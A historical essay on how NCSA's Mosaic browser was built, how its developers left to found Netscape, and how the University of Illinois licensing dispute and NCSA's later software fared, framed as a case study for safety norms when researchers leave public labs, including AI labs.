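# From Mosaic to Netscape: what happens to safety norms when researchers leave a publicly funded lab to build the commercial version

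## NCSA and the making of Mosaic, 1985 to 1993

Mosaic was the first widely used web browser. Programmers at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a publicly funded computing centre at the University of Illinois, released the first version in January 1993. In 1994 several of them left and, with the entrepreneur Jim Clark, started the company that became Netscape, whose browser soon took most of Mosaic's users. NCSA was a public-interest lab, meaning a university, state-funded or nonprofit research organisation whose stated purpose is not profit. Netscape was a spin-out, meaning a company that former members of an organisation start to work on the same technology.

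Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have since made similar moves. The founders of Anthropic came from OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, and some of the researchers behind the image generator Stable Diffusion came from a university group in Munich. Such moves raise the worry that researchers leave a lab's caution behind when they go. Whether that happened with Mosaic depends first on how much caution there was at NCSA and who exercised it.

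### The centre and its money

In the early 1980s American universities had hardly any supercomputers of their own. Larry Smarr, an Illinois astrophysicist who worked on black holes, had to beg machine time from friends at government military labs and in Germany, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Supercomputer Network Gives U.S. a Chance to Catch Up* (1985). In 1983 he and seven colleagues sent an unsolicited proposal to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research. Two years later the NSF announced it would spend $200 million over five years on four supercomputer centres. The programme eventually had five, including NCSA, which opened in January 1986 with Smarr as director.

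The NSF was NCSA's main funder but never its only one. In its guide to the Macintosh version of Mosaic, NCSA listed its funders as the NSF, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (the Pentagon's research arm), other federal agencies, the state of Illinois, the university and industrial partners. Companies were already funding NCSA years before Mosaic appeared. According to NCSA's own history, its programme for companies began in 1987, and the drug maker Eli Lilly was among the first to join.

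The centre's job was to help scientists compute, which included connecting them to the machines. NCSA set up a Software Development Group for this purpose. The group's first well-known product, NCSA Telnet, let scientists use a supercomputer from a window on a desktop PC or Mac. The same group later developed Mosaic.

In November 1991 the U.S. Congress passed the *High-Performance Computing Act of 1991*, which Senator Al Gore had introduced, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 9 December. It authorised $213 million for the NSF's part of a national computing programme in fiscal 1992, rising to $413 million in 1996, and one of its stated purposes was to develop software tools faster and distribute them more widely. The Act is only loosely linked to Mosaic, though popular histories often credit it, because an authorisation sets a ceiling and Congress votes the actual money separately.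 Lawrence Brandt, then an NSF programme manager, traced Mosaic's support to a scheme for giving undergraduates research experience in *NSF's place in the history of the Web and Digital Government* (2000). The scheme gave the supercomputer centres small supplements, typically no more than $40,000 to $60,000 a year, and NCSA directed its share to the Software Development Group, where Marc Andreessen, then an undergraduate, drew on it. Aleks Totic, who wrote the Macintosh version, recalled in Internet History Podcast's *It Was 20 Years Ago Today* (2014), a collection of interviews with the developers, that the project belonged to no particular grant and was funded from the general budget. The NSF now describes Mosaic as a product of NSF-funded research, which is fair, though the agency never commissioned a browser.

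### Browsers, servers and pages

The World Wide Web came from another public lab, CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Tim Berners-Lee, a software engineer there, developed it from 1989 as a way to link documents on different computers. A web server is a program that stores documents on one computer and sends them out on request. A browser is the program on the reader's computer that requests a document, displays it, and fetches the next one when the reader clicks a link.

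Authors write the documents in HTML (HyperText Markup Language), which uses short tags to mark headings, links and lists. HTTP (HyperText Transfer Protocol) is the set of rules for requests and replies between browser and server. A URL (Uniform Resource Locator) is the address of a single file on the internet.

This arrangement created two safety risks. Early HTTP sent everything unencrypted, so anyone with access to the line could read it. Browsers also received files from strangers, and Mosaic passed some of them, such as sound files and certain images, to helper programs on the reader's computer. A carelessly chosen helper program could do serious damage.

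### From a night project to a popular program

In 1992 Joseph Hardin, who managed NCSA's Software Development Group, and his colleague Dave Thompson heard about Berners-Lee's work. According to Living Internet, an online history, they downloaded an early browser called ViolaWWW and showed the group the web by connecting to the server at CERN. Chris Wilson, who later worked on the Windows version, recalled that Thompson showed it to Andreessen, who then started building a new browser at night. Eric Bina, a staff programmer, joined him and wrote much of the difficult code.

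The dates of Mosaic's early releases survive in the archive of www-talk, the mailing list used by the web's few dozen developers, and MacManus follows them closely in *1993*. On 14 January 1993 Andreessen asked for volunteers to test a new browser. On 23 January he announced version 0.5, "by the power vested in me by nobody in particular". It ran only on the X Window System, the graphical environment of Unix workstations, so it was mostly limited to universities and research labs. Berners-Lee was the first to reply. He copied the files to CERN's server, praised practical features such as printing and bookmarks, and sent bug reports. New versions came out every week or two through February and March. One of them displayed pictures inside the page, a feature Andreessen had working before the list had agreed on how to do it. Version 1.0 followed on 21 April.

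Other programmers in the basement wanted to join the project. Totic worked on the Macintosh version, and Wilson and Jon Mittelhauser, both students, worked on the Windows version. The three versions shared no code. The programmers would think up a feature together in the middle of the night, then race to finish it first. Nobody had assigned most of this work, and Wilson remembered that the group generally let people work on what interested them. Rob McCool, another student, wrote a companion web server.

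Accounts differ on when the ports came out. MacManus writes that versions for all three systems were working by September 1993, and NCSA's guide for Windows users dates the Mac and Windows releases to that fall. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *NCSA Web browser 'Mosaic' was catalyst for Internet growth* dates them to December. Test versions circulated before the final releases, which probably explains most of the gap.

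Mosaic had a large effect. In late 1992 there were 26 known web servers in the world, one of them at NCSA. By the end of 1993 Matthew Gray, a researcher at MIT, counted 623 sites, and that December the *New York Times* ran an article about Mosaic that mentioned the web only some way down. The university reported more than a million downloads within a year of release and double that by 1995, when Mosaic was gaining 70,000 new users a month. The NSF's summary of a later award to Hardin gave a lower figure of over 300,000 copies. Upgrades may explain part of the gap, since a download count includes each one and Mosaic had many. The NSF summary may also be older than the award it describes. NCSA's server was under such strain that the lab had to warn users its home page might not load when they started the program.

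Hardin asked for help. Brandt agreed to review a proposal for $1 million a year over three years, and the reviewers liked it, but nearly all of the centres programme's budget of over $40 million went on running the centres. Brandt and two colleagues from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission then raised the money in pieces of $100,000 from interested agencies. The resulting NSF award of $3.73 million started on 15 September 1994. The lab had already written Mosaic, its most successful program, with little funding, and Andreessen, the program's lead author, had left for California by the beginning of that year.

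### Was it an official project?

Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols, wrote that NCSA had no more sanctioned the work on Mosaic than CERN had sanctioned the web. He called it "a kind of skunkworks project", the usual term for a small team that works outside normal management. Carpenter (2018) quotes his message in *anybody know the history of the group at NCSA that developed Mosaic*. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *Marc Andreessen on Building Netscape & the Birth of the Browser*, use the phrase "a renegade browser".

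Hardin gave a different account, from the centre's side, in *Joseph Hardin* (Severance, 2014), an interview for the IEEE Computer Society. He said Mosaic grew out of an existing culture at NCSA of building network tools that ordinary people could use. The Computer History Museum's *Joseph Hardin and Larry Smarr* credits the two managers with putting the institution's full resources behind the browser. Living Internet also describes Hardin as managing a funded project from early on, with Andreessen as software lead.

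Mittelhauser's recollection reconciles most of this. He said Mosaic was a side project, separate from the students' main assignments, and became the official one once it attracted public notice. That change may have come quickly. On 20 February 1993, four weeks after version 0.5, Andreessen wrote a technical summary that already called the program NCSA Mosaic and set out terms for companies. Yet anyone who wanted a licence was to "contact the author", so a student was handling commercial enquiries for a university. "Skunkworks" describes the project well in the winter of 1992 to 1993 but poorly by the following autumn, when the centre was assigning staff and managers to Mosaic, to the annoyance of the people who had written it.

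The dispute over credit also bears on review before release, because a lab is unlikely to have decided who should check work it hasn't asked for. The university still had a claim to the result, whether or not anyone had planned it.

### Free to use, not free to sell

That claim was copyright. In his February summary, Andreessen had written that companies could use Mosaic internally at no charge and could buy a licence to modify or distribute it. Under the full notice from NCSA (1993), the Board of Trustees of the University of Illinois owned the software. Anyone could use it free of charge for academic, research or internal business purposes, and could pass on copies if they included the notice and did not charge for them. Users could also modify it, which was slightly more generous than the February terms, but anyone who distributed a modified copy had to notify NCSA and tell recipients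 that it was not the original. Anyone who wanted to build the code into a product for sale, or distribute it to make a commercial product work, had to negotiate with the university first.

Mosaic was not open source, though people sometimes call it that. Anyone could read the Unix source code on a public server, but those restrictions still applied. From March 1994, NCSA released the Mac and Windows source code only to people who signed a form, stated their purpose and agreed to keep the code confidential (NCSA, 1994).

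On 30 April 1993, nine days after the release of Mosaic 1.0, CERN let anyone use the web's protocol and code, and sell what they made with it, without paying a royalty. Mosaic contained some of that code because its developers had built on CERN's client library. But NCSA kept the copyright on Mosaic, so a company that wanted to sell a browser had to either get the university's permission to use Mosaic or write its own from scratch.

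NCSA also used the notice to limit its liability, supplying the software "as is" and accepting no responsibility for any damage to users. The 1994 form added that the software was a research tool without warranty of accuracy. The centre was also not equipped to look after paying customers. IndustryWeek's *National Center for Supercomputing Applications* pointed out that the centre had no support desk for commercial use.

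### Safety norms at the lab

A safety norm is a shared expectation about what developers must test, disclose, limit or withhold before or after releasing a system. For a browser in 1993, the dangers were that a hostile page could run commands on the user's computer, an eavesdropper could intercept what the user typed, and someone could record which pages the user visited.

Formal review before release was thin or absent. The clearest case is from April 1994. Bina had found a serious security flaw in the way Mosaic handled telnet links, which open a login session on another computer. He hurried out version 2.3 to fix it, and apologised in NCSA's *Help On Mosaic Version 2.3* to people whose promised features had missed the release. He then found that the fix was also faulty and withdrew it. He apologised again in *NCSA Mosaic for X 2.4 available* (Bina, 1994), "with great embarrassment", to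 the 2,135 people who had already downloaded it. Bina both rushed the release and took the blame, which suggests that one programmer could ship a security fix to thousands of users without a second person checking it.

Disclosure habits, however, were good. On 29 September 1993 Andreessen (1993), in *how to make your own security hole*, warned the www-talk list about a risk in a test version he had just released, which let users choose which program should open each type of file. He explained that if users set it to pass shell scripts (files of commands) to the program that executes them, and then visited a page that served such a script, the remote server could run whatever it liked on their computers. He stressed that Mosaic did not do this by default. NCSA's *executing shell scripts* explained why someone might want the feature anyway, for instance to launch programs on a local network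 from a page of links, and discussed the security concerns.

McCool did something similar for the server in February 1994, when he posted *HTTP, CGI, and security* to Bugtraq, a public mailing list about security flaws, and asked readers to look over his advice on writing safe scripts and tell him what he had missed (McCool, 1994). Outsiders also pressed for security. In a www-talk exchange about a flaw in how browsers treated links to Gopher, an older menu-based system, one participant insisted that the web should be safe for beginners to explore. Another, in *Re: WWW Security Hole*, warned that without an answer it was comfortable with, his site would have to take Mosaic off all its machines and would probably never put it back. Nobody at NCSA was obliged to listen, but the threat mattered to people who cared so much about their users.

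The standard version of Mosaic had no encryption. In April 1994 hfinney (1994) quoted, on a cryptography mailing list, a press release for a separate "secure" Mosaic with digital signatures for contracts and provision for sensitive data such as credit card numbers. In June *Secure Mosaic / Net surfing* (Vince, 1994) passed on instructions for adding encryption to HTTP, along with questions about what extra software was needed and how users would get their keys. Brandt recalled that the federal agencies that pooled funds for Mosaic also prompted NCSA to add security based on public and private keys, but that consortium was in place only by 1994, and until then ordinary users had no protection against eavesdroppers unless they added it themselves.

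The one open disagreement over a norm was about privacy. Totic said that some of the higher-ups wanted Mosaic to track everybody who used it and send the data back to NCSA for a huge social study. The developers thought this "insane" and refused. Totic is the only source for this story, and he told it twenty years later, after falling out with his managers, so it deserves some caution. If he is right, the people who stopped the public lab from tracking its users were the ones who soon left for a company.

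The law did little to govern Mosaic's safety. The 1991 Act required the President to provide for security standards on federal research networks and gave the White House science office a year to report on how to protect the privacy of network users. Those duties applied to agencies and the network itself, and seem not to have covered a browser that students wrote at a federally funded centre and gave away. The safety norms around Mosaic were mostly the personal habits of Andreessen, Bina and McCool, whose work was open to scrutiny on the mailing lists. NCSA's written rules dealt mainly with ownership and liability.

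It would be easy, then, to credit a public lab with a caution it never practised as an institution and to blame a spin-out for losing it. Four questions guard against that, for Netscape and for the AI companies alike:

- What left? It may be people and their know-how, or also code, a name and a body of users.
- What stayed, and could the lab still do anything useful with it?
- Which safety norms existed before the departure, and did they belong to the institution or to the people who went?
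- Who set the norms afterwards: the spin-out, the old lab, a government, or a standards body (an organisation where competing parties agree on common technical rules)?

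## The move to Netscape and the settlement with the university, 1994 to 1995

Marc Andreessen finished his computer science degree in December 1993, left NCSA and moved to California for an ordinary job at Enterprise Integration Technologies (EIT), where he worked on web security products. He had already left Illinois when Jim Clark, who was leaving Silicon Graphics, first wrote to him. Popular accounts often skip the EIT job. In a message that Carpenter quotes, Vint Cerf says that Clark came to NCSA as head of Silicon Graphics and persuaded Andreessen and Eric Bina to start Netscape. The phrase "left to found a company" describes the colleagues who followed Andreessen a few months later better than it describes him.

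### From a job at EIT to a new company

In a 2019 interview with the investor Mike Maples, transcribed in Pattern Breakers' *Marc Andreessen*, Andreessen said he had not thought of starting a business when he graduated and needed a job. He recalled putting a link to his résumé on Mosaic's "About" page and receiving job offers from both coasts. He nearly joined the Sun Microsystems team that was developing the programming language later called Java.

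Clark had founded Silicon Graphics, which made powerful graphics workstations, and quit because his colleagues would not build cheaper machines. *The rise of Netscape* (Sprout, 1995) dates his exit to February 1994. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Jim Clark* (2020), Clark dated his first talks with Andreessen to January and said he had emailed him the day he quit. The month is uncertain, but the talks followed his resignation. Clark recalled that Andreessen had already graduated and had a job. Rob McCool, who wrote Mosaic's companion server, said Andreessen was bored at EIT.

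Clark had agreed not to recruit from Silicon Graphics, his old company, and most of the people he approached elsewhere were too cautious to join him. Bill Foss, a Silicon Graphics colleague, suggested Andreessen. Clark and Andreessen then met over dinners at Clark's house for about three months to discuss what to build. Their first plan was software for interactive television, but the equipment in the one serious trial cost about $16,000 per house. Their second was an online gaming network for Nintendo, but Nintendo's new console was two years away, and Clark worked out that Nintendo would own more than half of the company.

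By Clark's account, Andreessen had been sick of anything to do with Mosaic and proposed rewriting it only after both plans had failed. He told Clark that his friends at NCSA were about to graduate and take other jobs, so the two of them had better do something soon.

The two incorporated Mosaic Communications in Delaware on 4 April 1994, according to Netscape's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (1995), the document a company files before selling shares to the public. In the middle of the month they flew to Illinois and met the programmers at a hotel near the campus. Clark talked to each of them separately, then faxed offer letters to himself at the hotel for them to sign. Totic, who had written the Macintosh version of Mosaic, said the group walked into NCSA the next morning, a Thursday, and quit. By Saturday they were looking at apartments in California.

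Sources differ on how many developers went to the new company, mostly because they count different things. *Marc Andreessen*, a page from Mosaic Communications' website, lists five of the "six other original Mosaic developers": Bina, McCool, Totic, Jon Mittelhauser and Chris Houck. The Los Angeles Times' *Now You Don't Have to Be a Geek to Use the Net*, published in November 1994, also has five recruits, but out of seven. The sixth developer was presumably Chris Wilson, who had left NCSA at about the same time as Andreessen for Spry, a Seattle firm with its own version of Mosaic. The History of the Web counts six offer letters because it includes Lou Montulli, who wrote the text-only browser Lynx and came from outside NCSA. So six of Mosaic's original developers, counting Andreessen, joined the company. By June 1995 it had also hired people who had written web server software at CERN.

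### Why they left

The people involved cited credit, control, pay and the chance to run their own company as reasons for the move. Nearly all the testimony comes from those who left, and most of it was given twenty or more years later.

Clark emphasised the question of who got credit for Mosaic. He thought Larry Smarr, NCSA's director, had been part of an effort to claim it for the centre, though he added that he did not really want to accuse Smarr. Clark never worked at NCSA and spent much of 1994 fighting it, so his view of its managers is second-hand and not neutral. But the December 1993 *New York Times* article cited in ibiblio's *Marc Andreesen* did quote NCSA administrators without mentioning Andreessen or Bina, and it appeared in the month Andreessen graduated.

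The engineers talked more about control. Mittelhauser told the Internet History Podcast that the people NCSA put in charge of Mosaic had different goals from the people who wrote it. "Control was taken away and influence was taken away," he said. Licensees began to ask for particular features. Totic said that Andreessen had to leave if he couldn't lead. After Andreessen left, the others felt they had gone from being a team with a mission to being mere programmers. They missed his ability to persuade people. Bina recalled in Fortune's *Remembering Netscape* (2015) that Andreessen had first drawn him into the browser project by suggesting it was probably impossible.

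Wilson is a useful witness here because he never joined Netscape. He said the software group's charter was to write tools for scientific visualisation, and the web did not fit that charter well. Andreessen and some others wanted NCSA to drop everything else and put all its people on Mosaic, as a start-up would, but a research centre could not do that. This agrees with Joseph Hardin's view that Mosaic was a product of the centre's existing tool-building, which was a reason to fit it into the centre's work rather than reorganise the centre around it. Totic later said he felt more charitable towards the colleagues he had resented.

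The project was also short of money. Andreessen said the NSF refused a second grant while support emails rose from 100 a day to 200 and then 300. Lawrence Brandt of the NSF pieced together an award, but it started only in September 1994, about nine months after Andreessen left. Andreessen now thinks the agency was right to refuse, because its job was to fund research and answering customers' emails isn't research.

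Pay mattered more to the others. Mittelhauser and most of his colleagues earned $6.85 an hour, the top of the undergraduate scale. He remembered Clark and Andreessen offering about five times that, which would be about $34 an hour. McCool did not know what a stock option was but could see that the salary was enormous.

Andreessen told Sprout that starting a company in Illinois "seemed like sort of an unnatural act", but there was a precedent at NCSA. In 1990 Tim Krauskopf, who had developed NCSA Telnet, and others had founded Spyglass to sell technology from the centre under licence from the university. The Mosaic team could in principle have done the same, but nobody seems to have offered them the chance until Clark arrived with money and his reputation.

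Control is probably the best single explanation, since it accounts for both Andreessen's early departure and the others' readiness to follow him. The offer in April combined all four motives. Seven months later, Mittelhauser told the Los Angeles Times that it meant more money, no university bureaucracy, and a chance to finish what they had started. Safety is missing from all of these explanations. The closest is Totic's story of the quarrel over tracking Mosaic's users.

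### Writing the browser again without the old code

The University of Illinois owned Mosaic's code. Copyright protects the text of a program and, to some extent, its detailed structure, but not the idea of a browser or its functions, so anyone may write a new program that does the same things. Proving that the new program wasn't copied can be difficult, because a court can infer copying if the two programs are similar and the programmers had access to the original.

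Engineers have a standard way around this called a clean room. One group studies the old program and describes what it does, and a second group, which has never seen the code, builds a new program from the description. Clark's team could not do this because they had written the original. They followed a weaker rule, which was to start from nothing and never look at the old code. Clark then hired an expert to compare the two programs because he wanted evidence that would satisfy both himself and a judge. Mittelhauser said the audit cleared them.

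The rule was easier to keep because the web's languages and protocols were public and royalty-free, so the programmers could learn what a browser had to do without opening Mosaic. They also had little wish to reuse it, since each of its three separate versions had its own bugs. The new browser had one codebase for Unix, Windows and the Macintosh, which Mittelhauser said was almost unheard of at the time. McCool said they also handled memory properly this time. Andreessen wanted security features that the old design had lacked. The team aimed to make the browser feel at least ten times faster to users, and Mittelhauser said they succeeded.

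According to Montulli, they had finished the code by the end of August or the middle of September, about five months after the trip to Illinois. The first public test version, called Mosaic Netscape, came out on 13 October 1994.

The team needed only five months, which is fast for a program of that size, because they had learned from their mistakes on Mosaic. They knew which features users had asked for and which shortcuts had made Mosaic slow or unstable. They had spent a year answering its users' emails, and Andreessen said they knew who the users were and how to reach them. NCSA could not retain this knowledge by keeping the source code.

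The law gives employers limited protection for this kind of knowledge. Trade-secret law covers specific information that the owner has taken care to keep confidential, and courts generally let people take their general skill and experience to the next job. The Unix version of Mosaic was hard to protect as a trade secret because anyone could read its source code. The Macintosh and Windows versions were easier to protect because NCSA released their code only under a promise of confidentiality. Employers can also use contracts, such as Clark's promise to Silicon Graphics, which led him to recruit in Illinois. But California, where the new company set up, has long refused to enforce most agreements that stop people working for a competitor.

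### What the university could claim

The dispute involved three kinds of claim. The trademark claim was the most awkward for the company, because the company had named itself after the university's program. Andreessen had thought this was normal. He assumed that companies were free to use a research project's name, as Sun Microsystems had done with the Stanford University Network. He later said it was unclear whether the university had a valid trademark, but conceded that the shared name was an "inconvenient fact". NCSA was by then licensing Mosaic to other companies for a fee, and buyers might confuse it with the new company's product.

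The second was copyright, which depended on whether anyone had copied code. The company denied that anyone had. The third was trade secrets, the hardest for the company to dismiss because the programmers clearly remembered how Mosaic worked. In November 1994 the Los Angeles Times reported that copyright and trade secrets were both still under discussion. Marcia Rotunda, the university's associate counsel, told the paper that the university had an obligation to protect its intellectual property.

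There was no patent claim, and Clark said nobody had patented anything about a web browser at that point. Spyglass's rights to Mosaic came from its licence, though a *Chicago Tribune* article of January 1995 credited the company with patents on the browser and caused some alarm on the web's mailing lists.

### The Spyglass master licence

A month after the programmers quit, the university signed a master licence with Spyglass, the firm that Krauskopf and others had founded. This kind of contract gives one firm the right to license a university's software to all other firms. The university therefore had Spyglass's interests to protect by the time the dispute began.

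The University of Illinois (1994) dated its master agreement with Spyglass to 19 May 1994. But the joint press release, Spyglass' *University of Illinois Assigns All Future Commercial Licensing Rights for NCSA Mosaic*, came out on 24 August and described the master licence as new, calling it an extension of a multimillion-dollar development and licensing agreement signed in May. Most likely, Spyglass became a commercial licensee in May and gained control of all future commercial licences in August, and the university later used the May date for the whole arrangement.

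Under the August terms the university honoured its existing licences and sent every new enquiry to Spyglass. Spyglass committed to very large volumes and in return could offer other firms low prices. It would also pass some of its improvements back to NCSA for the free version, which individuals could still download. Smarr said the arrangement would let NCSA's developers work on new capabilities, and the press release mentioned voice recognition, video and software agents that would search the internet. Spyglass had licensed more than 5 million copies by then and nearly 10 million by November.

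For Clark's company, this meant that any licence for Mosaic now had to come through a competitor. Critics accused the firm of arrogance for taking the Mosaic name and refusing to license the code. Clark said he had no wish to use the code and had offered to buy a licence only to remove any doubt about ownership. He wanted to pay a single fee, but Spyglass and the university wanted about 50 cents a copy. He planned to give the browser away to individuals and charge companies, so he would have owed a fee on every free copy. In 2019 he was still angry that Microsoft had, by his account, got the single payment he was refused. Both accounts can be true, because the negotiation failed over price.

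### Who sued whom

Histories of the web disagree on whether the dispute led to a lawsuit. The Computer History Museum's *Browser Wars* reports that NCSA sued. Living Internet's *Netscape* reports that the university sued almost at once and settled at Comdex, a computer trade show, that November. The History of the Web reports that NCSA only threatened to sue. In January 1995 a member of a web mailing list wrote that Spyglass had sued for patent infringement, and Andreessen (1995) replied that Spyglass had never sued Netscape for anything.

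Both founders remembered the company suing the university, rather than the reverse. Andreessen said the university did not sue but sent lawyers to warn the company's potential customers that it would, which scared buyers off without the university having to prove anything. The company then sued the university for restraint of trade and for interfering with its business. Clark said he filed in California because he wanted the case heard there, on his lawyer's advice held off serving the papers, and waited about 90 days for the university to notice. By his account, he served them the day before the filing would have lapsed, and the two sides made peace the following week. Counting back from the agreement of 21 December, he would have filed around the middle of September, before the browser was out.

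Documents from the time record a settlement but no lawsuit. The university's statement on the settlement mentions no suit by anyone, and neither does the account of the agreement in Netscape's prospectus, the part of its share filing written for investors. The prospectus describes a claim by the university or Spyglass as something that could still happen if Netscape failed to pay. A company about to sell shares would have had strong reason to disclose a suit that the university had already brought and dropped, so the accounts that say the university sued are almost certainly wrong.

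The evidence that the company filed its own suit comes from the founders' memories. Their accounts agree, and a suit that Clark served a week before settling could easily have gone unmentioned in both sides' public statements. But Clark's memory for dates is unreliable. He said the browser first shipped on 1 January 1995, whereas according to the prospectus it shipped in December 1994 and was on sale for the last two weeks of that year. The company probably did sue, but proving it would take a court record.

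### The new name and the agreement of 21 December

Mosaic Communications became Netscape Communications on 14 November 1994. In its press release, the company said it wanted its own identity and wanted to accommodate the university's concerns (Netscape, 1994). Clark called the change a gesture of good will. Andreessen later described it as part of the settlement, but it came five weeks before the settlement, and according to the university's statement, the agreement confirmed a decision the company had already made. The name changed at about the time of Comdex, which is probably why Living Internet places the settlement at Comdex.

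The final version of the browser, Netscape Navigator, went on sale in mid-December, about six days before the two sides signed the settlement. The company therefore began selling its main product while the university could still have challenged it.

The university announced the agreement on 21 December. Netscape could sell its software without a licence from the university or Spyglass but would not use the Mosaic name. The university did not assert any wrongdoing by the company. Michael Aiken, the chancellor, said everyone was a winner and that the university had protected "our intellectual property and our licensees". Neither side disclosed anything else at the time. In the oral history, Clark's interviewer recalled that people at both Netscape and NCSA had been under some kind of gag order, and Clark still declined to give the terms.

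The prospectus, six months later, gave more of the terms. The university and Spyglass promised not to sue over Netscape's past use of the word "Mosaic". They also promised not to bring copyright or trade-secret claims based on its use of former university employees, for present or future products. In return, Netscape would pay the university over two years, and if it missed payments, the claims could be revived.

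Lawyers call such a promise a covenant not to sue. Unlike a licence, it gave Netscape no right to use Mosaic's code, only an assurance that the university would not sue over Netscape's own. The clause on former employees mattered most, because in it the university gave up its claim to the knowledge its programmers had taken with them, for every product they would ever help Netscape make. The published terms covered names, code and people, and gave the university no say in how the browser would treat its users.

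### What it cost

Netscape listed the cost separately in its accounts, under the heading of a property rights agreement and related charges:

| | 4 April to 31 December 1994 | January to March 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $695,871 | $4,737,591 |
| Research and development | $2,031,986 | $1,981,292 |
| Property rights agreement and related charges | $2,486,688 | $500,000 |
| All operating expenses | $9,001,556 | $7,119,731 |
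| Net loss | $8,469,845 | $2,699,023 |

In 1994 the dispute cost the company 22% more than it spent on research and development, which covered writing the browser. The charge was more than a quarter of all operating expenses and over three and a half times revenue. Clark had put in $4 million to $5 million of his own money to start the firm, and the charge for the first nine months would have used up about half of that. In the next three months the charge fell to 25% of research spending.

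The charges for the two periods total $2,986,688, which fits ibiblio's figure of close to $3 million for the settlement and legal expenses together. The university received less than this, because the charges also include fees for experts and other professionals, trademark searches and related expenses. The prospectus does not give the university's share. Netscape expected further charges if it made certain kinds of agreement with two companies not named in the filing.

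Clark remembered the payment as a "little nominal amount". That is hard to reconcile with the 1994 accounts, but it looks fairer given Netscape's later growth. The market research firm Dataquest estimated in mid-1995 that two-thirds of the nine million browsers in use were Netscape's. At 50 cents each, those six million copies would have cost about $3 million, roughly as much as the whole dispute, and the cost would have kept rising with every new user. The fixed settlement was therefore a better deal for a company that planned to give its browser away.

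Clark believed that Illinois had lost far more than it gained. Stanford had given him an exclusive licence to the graphics chip he designed there, and he later gave Stanford $150 million. But he admitted that Silicon Graphics never used that design, so the licence cost Stanford nothing. Illinois, by contrast, had already promised Mosaic's commercial rights to Spyglass, so letting Netscape proceed without objection would have hurt its own licensee.

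## What became of the software left at NCSA, 1994 to 1998

When Mosaic's programmers resigned in April 1994, the University of Illinois kept everything they had written, including the browser and Rob McCool's web server. Spyglass, NCSA's master licensee, could sell Mosaic to other companies on NCSA's behalf. By 1998 NCSA had stopped developing browsers, volunteers had turned McCool's server into the most widely used one on the web, and Microsoft had launched Internet Explorer under a licence from Spyglass.

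### How Mosaic lost its users

Figures for browser use on the early web come from surveys and the logs of single sites, because nobody counted every browser. For the earliest figure, in *Results from the First World-Wide Web User Survey*, Pitkow and Recker posted a questionnaire on the web in January 1994 and found that over 97% of respondents used Mosaic. The true share was probably lower, because the questionnaire used on-screen forms. Few browsers except the Unix version of Mosaic could display these at the time, so many people with other software could not answer.

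Brian Behlendorf, who worked on *Wired* magazine's website, used its logs to count visits by browser. Behlendorf (1994), *Relative popularity of browsers*, recorded 20,800 connections to the magazine's home page over two weeks in August 1994. Together, NCSA's versions of Mosaic made up about 73% of them. Fifteen connections came from programs identified as Mozilla or WinMozilla, the unreleased browser that became Netscape. On 13 October, the day Netscape's first public test version came out, the browser already accounted for 13.3% of visits. That count covered only about 1,100 visits, and *Wired* readers were probably quicker than most to try a new browser.

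Later figures come mostly from Netscape and Microsoft, each citing outside research that favoured it. In June 1996 Netscape cited an International Data Corporation estimate that 38 million people used its browser, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Netscape Navigates to the Top in Browser Popularity Survey*. The following January Microsoft (1997) cited a study of people who had just bought a PC. Its figures leave at most about a quarter of those buyers for Mosaic and all other browsers combined.

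| Date | What was counted | NCSA Mosaic | Netscape | Internet Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1994 | Survey respondents (Pitkow and Recker) | over 97% | not yet released | not yet released |
| August 1994 | Visits to *Wired* (Behlendorf) | about 73% | under 0.1% | not yet released |
| 13 October 1994 | Visits to *Wired* (Behlendorf) | about 57% | 13.3% | not yet released |
| Mid-1995 | Browsers in use (Dataquest's estimate) | no figure | about 67% | no figure |
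| January 1997 | New PC buyers (Microsoft) | no figure | 44% | 32% |

In January 1997 the trade news service Tech Monitor ranked Mosaic third, behind Netscape and Microsoft. Its claim that Mosaic had held nearly 100% of the market less than two years earlier can't be right, since Netscape had most of the market by mid-1995.

NCSA kept working on Mosaic, but slowly. According to the release history in *Mosaic*, a page on the University of Maryland's website, NCSA released the first trial version of Mosaic 2.0 in January 1994 and the finished one in October 1995. In December 1994 it was still able to release the first major browser that displayed tables as the draft HTML 3 standard described them. But by July 1995 it was adding features that Netscape had introduced, and the last version of Mosaic dropped some improvements that NCSA had already tried out on the Macintosh.

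Behlendorf had worried about this when the university announced the master licence. In *NCSA's un-free browser* (Behlendorf, 1994), he asked what incentive anyone would have to keep the free Mosaic comparable to the version Spyglass was selling. "I feel like Richard Stallman's sold GNU to Sun," he wrote, comparing the deal to the best-known champion of free software selling his life's work to a computer company. Spyglass could decide how many of its improvements to pass back. But the licence can't explain how quickly Netscape gained users in October, because the agreement was only seven weeks old. The loss of the programmers, who were now writing the competing browser, is a better explanation.

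NCSA released Mosaic 3.0 in January 1997 and announced that it would be the last version. The lab turned to Java programming tools and web collaboration software. Living Internet attributes the decision to end Mosaic to the large development teams Netscape and Microsoft had by then. People who kept using Mosaic could no longer count on NCSA for security fixes.

### A server without its author

McCool's server, NCSA httpd, had been nearly as dominant as Mosaic. In Pitkow and Recker's survey, 71% of the people who ran a web server used it, and it received the highest average rating of the four servers. It was still the most popular server in February 1995, but its development had stalled after McCool left, according to the Apache HTTP Server Project's *About Apache*.

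People who ran websites started repairing the server software themselves. At HotWired, *Wired*'s online magazine, Behlendorf needed the server to check passwords for far more readers than it could handle, so he wrote a patch, a short list of changes that others could apply to their own copies. According to Cybercultural's *1995*, he found other site owners writing patches too, many of which never reached the official version because McCool had left.

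Then Thomas Lopatic, who ran the server on a machine at the University of Munich, discovered that a stranger could make it execute commands. By 14 February 1995 Christopher Davis and others were discussing his report on Bugtraq, the security mailing list where McCool had once asked for advice. Three days later the CERT Coordination Center, a team at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes warnings about software flaws, issued an alert titled *NCSA HTTP Daemon for UNIX Vulnerability* (1995).

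The flaw was a buffer overflow. The server set aside memory for 256 characters of text, then copied text in without checking its length. Longer text spilled into the neighbouring memory, and if an attacker chose the extra characters carefully, the computer would run them as instructions. Someone had already published a program that broke into Hewlett-Packard machines this way, with step-by-step directions. The faulty file was dated 7 May 1994, so apparently nobody had revised it since shortly after McCool left.

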